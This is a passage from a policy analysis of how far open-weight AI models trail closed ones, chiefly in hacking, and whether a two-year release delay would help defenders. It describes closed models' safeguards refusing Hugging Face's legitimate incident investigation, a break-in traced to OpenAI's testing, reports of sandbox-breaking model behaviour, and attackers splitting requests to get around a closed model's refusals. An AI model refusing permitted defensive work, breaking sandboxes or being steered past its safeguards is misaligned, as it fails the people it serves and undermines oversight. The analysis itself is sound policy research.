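| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

DeepSeek's own figure is the lowest partly because developers can train towards a public test, either deliberately or by failing to remove its questions from their training data. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it knew the results and included two that are not public. One of these, PortBench, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% on it and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 90% and 91%.

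GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern. CAISI found it level with the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on GPQA-Diamond but 19 points behind on PortBench. In a wider comparison of 17 benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

The private figure may be somewhat too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, and a badly configured server can lower the score. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published results. Private tests are still probably the better guide to how a model handles work its developer did not anticipate.

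Some public tests have also become so easy that they no longer separate the best models. If every model scores above 90%, a large difference in ability may appear as only a point or two. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that using one set of benchmarks for all models is a mistake, because each benchmark suits models from a particular era.

CAISI deals with this by estimating how hard each task is, using a method from the statistics of school exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

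p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so a task that every model solves has little influence on the ranking. It then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best closed model in the comparison, scored 1,260. A lag of eight months can therefore mean a large difference in ability, because those 460 points multiply the odds by about 14 and GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

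Open-weight models tend to lag further behind on long tasks than on short ones, as both of those in AISI's July tests did. A model can know every technique an attack requires and still fail because it forgets what it has found or keeps repeating a failed step. Serious attacks on companies usually take many steps, so the simulated networks may be more relevant to them than the short tasks, although the evidence is thinner. This weakness may be fading. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on the company's long attack scenarios at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so by the summer.

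The lag also varies by skill. In the same month that Kimi K3 did badly on the V8 flaws, it beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records that open-weight models trailed by about seven months at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

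The measured lag also depends on how hard testers try to get the best out of a model. AISI made no special effort to do this with the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. A larger token budget can have a much greater effect. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that when GPT-5.3-Codex retried its failed tasks with 10 million tokens, the length of task it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Attackers with a downloaded model can experiment for as long as they like, so tests with a modest budget may overstate how far behind the frontier that model is in practice.

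However, open-weight models are probably further behind the best models in existence than these lags suggest. Epoch and Raschka both note that closed developers may have reached a score earlier with a model they did not release, and all the lags above are measured from the public frontier (or, for Claude Mythos Preview, from a model that a developer let outsiders test).

The best-supported estimate of the lag in hacking ability is four to seven months, because AISI, CAISI and Epoch reached compatible figures with different tests. The evidence on general ability is less clear. Raschka's estimate of 64 days is probably too short, because the lag is much longer on private tests, and six to ten months seems more plausible.

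### Why open-weight models trail, and how they catch up

Open-weight developers seldom reach a capability first, probably mainly because they have less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train V4 Pro. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, nearly seven times as many. CAISI nevertheless found the two models about equally capable, although DeepSeek reached that level eight months after OpenAI.

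That fall in cost is also why the lag is short. MIRI predicted in 2024 that better chips and training methods would let more and more developers match an existing model. Developers who come second also know that it can be done, and often roughly how. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model of the same kind, came out 130 days later, which is the lag Raschka gives for it. DeepSeek published a description of its training method along with the weights, so the next developer had even less to work out.

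Distillation may shorten the lag further, because the developer does not have to rediscover everything itself. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. The suggestion remains unproven. GPT-5.5 came out only 54 days before GLM-5.2, so Z.ai would have had to distil it quickly.

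A model trained on another model's answers, a method called distillation, may also have gaps. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at the hardest attacks. This is plausible, because a distilled model learns mainly from the answers the other model gives, and closed developers try to stop their models from helping with attacks. But Kimi K3 could equally have had too little training on such tasks, and we can't tell from the test results which explanation is right.

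Developers can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch. Training usually starts with a huge amount of text, which produces a base model. In a shorter stage called post-training, the model then practises particular kinds of work. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that the two have the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". This makes the lag hard to forecast, because an open-weight developer can close part of it without first assembling the computing power for another base model.

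Part of the lag is a business decision. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for some weeks before it published the weights, and it could have waited longer or published them immediately. None of these causes fixes the lag at four months or any other length.

### What it costs to run an open-weight model

Open-weight models are usually cheaper to run than the closed models they match. AISI calculated that one 100-million-token attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, the average costs were as follows.

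| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 |

These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so real costs may differ.

At these prices, an attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the cost of one with Claude Opus. A less reliable model can be better value if its failures are partly random, but extra attempts won't help if it always gets stuck at the same step. The price advantage is much smaller against cheap closed models. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

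Downloading a leading open-weight model is much easier than running it at home. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would need 1.4 terabytes of memory. A top gaming graphics card, the RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes, so Kimi K3 would need about 44 cards.

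Similar capabilities reach ordinary computers later, through smaller models. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single graphics card costing under $2,500 could run open-weight models that matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch cautioned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

Ahmad Osman, a practitioner, expects a slower pace for the latest models. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), he predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 in about 18 months, or late 2027, and called the estimate conservative. That would be nearly two years after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the closed model that GLM-5.2 matched at hacking.

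A criminal does not have to wait for this, because anyone can rent larger machines by the hour. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on cloud servers. But the rental company may notice misuse or keep records that police can demand, and a criminal avoids that risk by running the model at home.

### The missing measurement in biology

None of these evaluations measured how far open-weight models trail in the skills needed to make a biological weapon. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. But CAISI was testing the model's safeguards. It scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, without checking whether the answers were correct.

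General science tests offer only a hint of how far open-weight models lag in practical laboratory help. On FrontierScience, a set of difficult problems in physics, chemistry and biology, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 74.5% and GPT-5.5 at 79%. The difference is small, but the problems have short written answers and do not test whether a model can help a novice notice that a cell culture has failed and work out why. The lag in that kind of help could be shorter than the lag in hacking, because a developer might get much of the knowledge from published papers, or longer, because practical laboratory experience is hard to write down and harder to test.

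## What would a two-year delay release, and when?

In December 2026, a two-year delay would let developers publish models about as capable as the best closed models of December 2024, such as o1, which OpenAI released that month. Epoch AI judged in January 2025 that the newly released DeepSeek-R1 rivalled o1, and open-weight developers have since passed that level. Under the rule, DeepSeek would have had to wait until late 2026 to release R1.

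The table applies the rule to some of the matches that testers have found, adding two years to the closed model's release date.

| Open-weight model | Published | Closed model it matched | Earliest date under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1, December 2024 | December 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | August 2027 |
| GLM-5.2 (hacking) | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | February 2028 |
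| Kimi K3.1 Pro (hacking) | November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | June 2028 |

All four models came out sooner than a two-year delay would have allowed, and nobody can recall them. A government that adopted the rule today could only delay more capable models. The hacking ability of open-weight models would then stay at the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro for about 18 months, until the rule allowed the release of models that capable.

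Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, partly for defensive work, so a two-year delay would allow the release of an equivalent open-weight model in April 2028. The date would be later if the two years ran from the day the general public could use a model that good, and earlier if they ran from the day Anthropic finished training it, which outsiders can't easily check. If Claude Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as the preview was, people could download a model with roughly the preview's hacking skill by November 2026, 17 months before the delay would allow it.

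By December 2028 the rule would allow equivalents of today's best public models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### How much progress fits into two years

The evaluator METR measures progress in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The hacking study in the last section used a similar measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

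If the frontier's horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(24/*d*) in two years. In early 2025, METR estimated the doubling time at seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated it with more tasks and found faster growth in recent years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest estimate, 3.6 months.

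| Doubling time | Models it covers | Doublings in two years | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2019 to early 2025 | 3.4 | 11-fold |
| 131 days | 2023 to 2025 | 5.6 | 48-fold |
| 3.6 months | Estimate of November 2026 | 6.7 | 100-fold |
| 89 days | 2024 to 2025 | 8.2 | 300-fold |

Actual pairs of models show the same acceleration. METR estimates a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released almost two years later, which is a 17-fold gap. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had one of 320 minutes, an 89-fold gap. Estimates for single models are very uncertain. At the extremes of METR's ranges for the second pair, the gap could be as small as 23-fold or as large as about 450-fold.

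The doubling time is more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But because the growth is exponential, a 10% error in the 3.6-month figure could make the two-year gap as small as 67-fold or as large as 170-fold.

It is also unclear how large a difference in capability a 100-fold gap in time horizon represents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI models, while outside that range tasks get steadily harder with each doubling of the time humans need. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.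 Most of the progress from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 probably came above 30 minutes. Frontier models are now past the range where longer tasks are barely harder, so the next 100-fold gain could be a bigger change in capability than the last one.

Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these horizons are far longer than the ones OpenAI and Google observe in their own work. At 80% success, the horizons forecasters extrapolate from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is good evidence that models do worse on messy work than on tidy tests. It doesn't by itself shrink the gap between models two years apart, because overstating every model's horizon by the same factor leaves the ratios between them unchanged. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October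 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, two years of progress will lengthen horizons in ordinary work by much less than 100-fold.

Hacking is closer to METR's tests than most work, since an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has succeeded. The time horizon for hacking doubles every 5.7 months, so the two-year gap is about 19-fold. There is no comparable figure for biology. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, with very different horizons, but Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. In those fields, unlike in laboratory experiments, a computer can check the answer and developers can train a model on the results.

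### When a bigger lead helps

Suppose an attacker's model writes fraudulent emails and a bank's model inspects them. The outcome depends partly on how much better the bank's model is, so a 100-fold lead helps the bank more than an 11-fold lead.

Suppose a human expert could break into a small clinic's network in five hours, and no model protects it. A model with a five-hour horizon for this kind of work would succeed about half the time. The clinic is no safer if the best closed model has a horizon of 500 hours rather than 50, unless somebody uses that model to defend it. The risk depends on the absolute capability of the attacker's model, which the two-year rule doesn't limit.

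Faster progress therefore helps the bank, because it widens the defenders' lead, but hurts the clinic, because each model released after the two-year wait is more capable. The rule now permits models with time horizons of an hour at most, judging by METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out slightly later than they did. Kinniment and colleagues estimate time horizons of up to 27 hours for today's public models, on a newer and harder set of tasks. The rule would permit equivalent open-weight models in late 2028.

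Some targets stay exposed even if their owners have the better model. Lee (2026), in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, writes for the security company Cisco Talos that some of the flaws AI finds are effectively impossible to patch. Lee recommends dividing networks into separate parts and filtering their traffic, and Cisco sells products for this. These measures can work, but the owner has to install them. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, argues that repairs are limited because modern programs work together across several organisations that don't share their code with one another, so nobody can fully verify the whole system, however good their tools are.

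### Why capabilities spread while the leaders pull ahead

The lead and the spread have a common cause, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In their model, a developer spends *i* dollars on computing power for training and gets performance *p*:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

The function *f*ₕ turns dollars into arithmetic operations and improves as chips become cheaper. The function *f*ₐ turns operations into performance and improves as researchers find better training methods. An improvement in either function has two effects. A given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it (the access effect). A given sum also buys more performance, so the developers who spend most can reach levels that nobody has reached before (the performance effect).

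The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that chips' performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and that the computing needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost of a fixed level of performance by a factor of about 13 in two years (2 × 2^(24/9)). If language models followed the same pattern, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost under $8 million by the time the rule allowed its release. Many more developers could then build a substitute, including some who ignore the rule.

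Pilz and colleagues describe how a hypothetical "Capability X" spreads through three groups. The largest investors reach it first. As costs fall, companies with moderate budgets can train a model that has it, and finally individuals can. By then the largest investors have reached newer capabilities, which might be a new danger or a defence against X. In practice they also raise their spending faster than others and keep their best methods secret, which widens their lead.

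Publishing weights also narrows the lead because it lets everyone skip the cost of training, which is probably one reason why the measured lag is months and not years. The lead also shrinks on tasks where, past some point, better performance is of no more use. Programs could already recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so today's best model has almost no advantage at that task. If an old model can already write a fraudulent email that its victim can't tell from a real one, two more years of progress won't make the email much more convincing, though that progress may not help a filter catch it either. Pilz and colleagues note that the leaders could still run many more copies of their model than an attacker can afford. That helps with searching a large amount of code for flaws, but not when no defence exists.

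Defenders may also need permission to use their lead. A model that stops intruders in real time needs access to sensitive networks and the authority to act without waiting for human approval. A model that protects people from manipulation may have to read their private messages, which many people would reasonably refuse to allow.

### A released model can improve

People can make a model more capable after its release in several ways, which the comparison so far does not include.

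The first is to give it better software to work with. A harness is the program around a model that supplies its tools and organises its work. *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* (Iozzo, May 2026) compared open-weight models with Anthropic's Opus at finding bugs. The open-weight models did worse on harder programs, but a good harness closed most of the gap. Further training also helped. GLM-5.1, which has the same base model as GLM-5, matched Opus throughout the comparison. Z.ai did that training itself, but anyone with the weights and enough computing power can try the same.

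Letting a model work for longer can improve its results as much as months of progress would. The larger token budget lengthened GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking horizon by nearly 1.8 doublings, equivalent to ten months of progress at the rate for hacking. If testers used the smaller budget to decide which closed model an open-weight model had matched, and an attacker used the larger one, only 14 months of the two-year delay would remain. Defenders can also give their own models larger budgets, so they may keep their lead in a direct contest, but the clinic has no model to run.

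Cheaper hardware has a similar effect. If performance per dollar doubles every two years, the same money buys twice as many attempts with the same weights.

Attackers can also combine an old open-weight model with a newer closed one. The closed model might refuse to carry out an attack but still write a better harness, or answer a series of harmless-looking questions about the difficult parts. The attacker would then use the open-weight model for the steps the closed model refuses. How much this helps the attacker depends on how well the closed model's developer spots such requests.

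A two-year wait makes surprises after release less likely. Researchers will have spent that time improving models of the same generation, so testers can try the candidate with harnesses and training methods that weren't available when the capability first appeared. They can't test it with methods invented after the release.

The problem would be much larger if the released model could do AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define this milestone roughly as the point where a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. If the forecast is right, a two-year rule would permit the release of an equivalent model in 2029. Anyone who could afford to run enough copies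 could use them to improve the model, so a test on release day would be a poor guide to what it could do a year later.

### Do old models stop mattering?

Some people expect old models to become harmless over time. Pilz and colleagues describe how this might happen in cybersecurity, where tools that use advanced models could find flaws before weaker models can exploit them. If a browser's developer finds and fixes every flaw that a 2026 model could find, and users install the fixes, then a criminal gains little by running that model against the browser in 2028, even with a million copies. The criminal might improve the model, but the developer can keep checking the browser with newer ones.

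Mcmurchie (2026) takes the opposite view in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, expecting the safeguards of Claude Fable 5.2 to be trivially easy to get round in 2035 and some of its capabilities, above all in biology, to be just as deadly as they are now. Mcmurchie admits that the essay's examples of possible damage are guesses. The reasoning about biology is sounder, because a better AI model does not make anyone immune to a virus. Pilz and colleagues likewise doubt that even a very capable protein-prediction model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one.

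Old models probably lose most of their power against actively maintained software that updates itself, and against people whose email provider runs an up-to-date filter. They remain dangerous to equipment that nobody can patch and to organisations that never install the fixes. In biology, an old model becomes less dangerous only if governments and companies build effective protections against what it can help someone make, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Without them, a model released after two years is as dangerous as it would have been if released immediately.

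## Can defenders with stronger models find software flaws first?

The two-year argument is strongest for software. A given version of a program has a finite number of flaws, and once somebody has written a fix, copying it costs almost nothing. Developers can also search a program for flaws before they release it. In 2026, one well-staffed team at the browser developer Mozilla used a stronger model to fix hundreds of flaws in a month. But public records suggest that most of the flaws AI found that year in volunteer-run software are still there.

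Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They expected this to favour attackers in missile defence, because every incoming missile needs its own interceptor. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of success, ten interceptors sent against ten missiles let two through on average, and twenty against twenty let four through. They reached a different answer for software, because fixing a flaw blocks every attempt to use it.

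### A model of the search

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers find a share *a* of them, and defenders independently find and fix a share *d*. Attackers can use only the flaws that they found and the defenders missed, so the number open to attack is

100 × *a* × (1 − *d*).

Garfinkel and Dafoe express the same result in terms of effort. If a program has *N* flaws and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, attackers who spend *A* against defenders who spend *D* can expect to hold

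E[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

usable flaws. The minimums are there because nobody can find more flaws than exist.

If both sides have equally good tools and search equally hard, *a* and *d* are the same.

| Share each side finds | Flaws open to attack |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 30% | 21 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 70% | 21 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 100% | 0 |

Better tools help attackers when each side has found only a few of a program's flaws, because the two sets barely overlap and nearly everything an attacker finds is still unfixed. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, better tools help defenders, because they leave fewer flaws that only attackers have found. Giving everyone the same improved model could therefore make a program safer or less safe, depending on what share of its flaws each side already finds. Nobody knows that share for most real programs, because nobody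 knows how many flaws they contain.

A delay leaves fewer flaws open to attack because defenders have a stronger model than attackers. If software has 100 flaws, and defenders with a new model fix 60% of them while attackers with an old model independently find 30%, then on average attackers know of 12 unfixed flaws. If attackers had the new model too, they would know of 24.

That protection is temporary unless the defenders keep fixing flaws. When the attackers' model improves enough to find 60% of the flaws, the number rises to 24 if the defenders have fixed no more, but falls to 6 if they have fixed 90% by then.

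### When the assumptions fail

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent. The 12 open flaws in the example would fall to none if defenders had found everything the attackers found, and rise to 30 if the two sides had found entirely different flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that attackers seldom find the same flaws as defenders, in which case defensive searching achieves little. They also suggest that automated tools may produce more overlap than people do, which would favour defenders.

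Some evidence from 2026 suggests that different people are finding the same flaws. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find in other people's software. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reports that entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. VulnCheck thinks this happened because other people found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. If so, attackers may be finding many of them too, and finding the same flaws as attackers protects users only if the fixes arrive first.

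The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. Real programs change constantly, and every change may introduce a problem, as the security blog Shostack + Friends warns. That includes changes that fix older flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would have a decisive advantage if they could find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appeared.

The argument also assumes that effort uncovers flaws at a constant rate until none are left, though the last flaws are probably the hardest to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered diminishing returns and found that attackers still gain first and defenders later.

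The most doubtful assumption is that defenders fix a flaw as soon as they find it. Suppose the software has 100 flaws, and defenders have found 60 but fixed only six when attackers start looking. Attackers who find 30% of the unfixed flaws then have about 28 to use, compared with 30 if the defenders had done nothing. Even after someone writes a fix, users may take a long time to install it.

### What Mozilla did with a stronger model

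Mozilla develops the Firefox browser, which hundreds of millions of people use. Its engineers had tried older models, such as GPT-4, but these raised too many false alarms to be practical. Results improved when they built a harness that made the model create and run a test for each suspected flaw, so it could discard the ones it couldn't reproduce.

In early 2026 Anthropic's researchers spent two weeks searching Firefox for flaws with Claude Opus 4.6. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of these high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

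The researchers also asked the model to turn the flaws into working attacks. It succeeded in only two cases after several hundred attempts, and those attacks worked only in a test version with some of the browser's protections removed. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that defenders had the advantage because the model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, but they did not expect that advantage to last very long. A month later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks by itself.

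Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026. The monthly totals in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Willison, 2026) add up to 420 fixes for the previous 15 months.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* breaks down the 423 bugs fixed in April. Mythos Preview found 271 that were fixed in a single release, Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla's staff found the remaining 111, about a third each with Mythos Preview, other models and older methods. Mythos Preview therefore found roughly 310 in total. Some of the bugs had been in the browser for 15 or 20 years.

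Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high-severity, but they weren't necessarily 180 separate ways for criminals to get into people's computers. Mozilla doesn't usually build an attack to check whether a bug is exploitable, because it would rather spend the time fixing more bugs. Attackers also generally need several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of protection, which makes it more valuable to fix even some of them. If an attack needs one flaw in each of two layers, halving the number of unfixed flaws in both removes three quarters of the possible pairs.

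Earlier design work also helped. The logs showed the models repeatedly trying one route through the browser's defences and failing, because Mozilla had changed the design to block the whole route instead of fixing individual flaws.

In April Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Mozilla acknowledged in May that it had not found all the flaws, and Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports that a release in late October fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them high-severity. This number is hard to compare with earlier ones because Mozilla used to group many internally discovered bugs into one public notice and now publishes a notice for each, as Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*.

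Firefox's experience is strong evidence that a prepared team can use early access to a model to fix software flaws within weeks. But few software projects have comparable resources. The Firefox team already had automated testing systems, over 100 people contributed code, and some of them worked long days for months.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Mozilla got early access through Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders but not to the public. Anthropic withheld the model because, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. The project is the closest thing so far to a real test of a preparation window.

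After the first month, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they considered high-severity or critical. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, including 400 that were high-severity or critical.

Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects and had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities by late May. The model rated 6,202 of them high-severity or critical. Human reviewers, mostly from outside security companies, checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 as real and agreed with the severity rating for 1,094.

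Fixing the flaws went much more slowly than finding them. Anthropic had reported 530 high-severity or critical flaws to the projects' maintainers, the people who look after the code, often as volunteers. The maintainers had fixed 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

VulnCheck has followed Anthropic's figures since then.

| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
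| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

These numbers look very bad for the delay argument, but the ledger probably misses many fixes. It covers only Anthropic's own search of open-source projects and leaves out the work of partners such as Mozilla, which fixed more flaws in one Firefox release than the whole ledger marks as fixed. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes when the ledger had 202. VulnCheck has traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic. Even if maintainers have fixed all 442, that is little more than 1% of the findings.

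Many of the findings may not matter much. According to Garrity, the model rated 91.5% of flaws as high-severity or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the example of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34, six were minor and 19 were false alarms, which still take up a person's time.

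Organisations that repair their own code have done better. Anthropic reported that business customers fixed over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. These customers did not have to persuade a volunteer in another organisation to act. This suggests that the number of people who can check and repair code now limits defence more than model strength does.

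The length of the delay matters. Anthropic's researchers had hoped to give defenders a head start, but in September they announced that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks. This was five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). By 8 October, six months after Glasswing began, Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities and had manually reviewed about 6,000 of them. At that rate, roughly 1,000 a month, reviewing the other 23,000 would take nearly two years, even if the search stopped.

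Anthropic has tried to speed this up by sending nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for them, and by letting maintainers request scans. The maintainers then have to check the reports, so this helps only when they have time. A two-year window would be much more useful than five months, but someone would still have to pay for the work.

The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that the restriction gave defenders much of a lead. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and complains that Anthropic has withheld the details needed to judge its claims. Anthropic accepts that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws. There is stronger evidence of a lead in building attacks, where Mythos Preview scored highest on two academic benchmarks, although Anthropic had supported the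 development of both benchmarks.

### When a closed model refuses to help

A stronger model doesn't help defenders if it refuses the work. Hugging Face ran into such refusals in July 2026 while investigating a break-in that OpenAI (2026) soon acknowledged came from its own testing.

Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring had caught the intrusion, and its staff wanted to reconstruct the attacker's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the log to leading closed models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

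The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, so the stolen passwords and keys in the log never left the company. The model helped them finish in hours work that would usually have taken days.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that the incident was a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an emergency, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

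The incident does count against a two-year delay, which would have kept GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face until 2028. The company would have had to use an open-weight model about as good as the best closed models of mid-2024, and it is unclear whether such a model could have done the analysis.

Closed developers can reduce this problem by giving verified defenders more access and by making safeguards less obstructive. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that Anthropic already had a programme that let verified security professionals use its models with some safeguards removed, and that in October it merged this programme and Glasswing into three levels of access. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early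 tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. But verification helps only those who apply before they need it, and some victims will not want to send stolen credentials to another company.

### Do defenders gain more from wide access?

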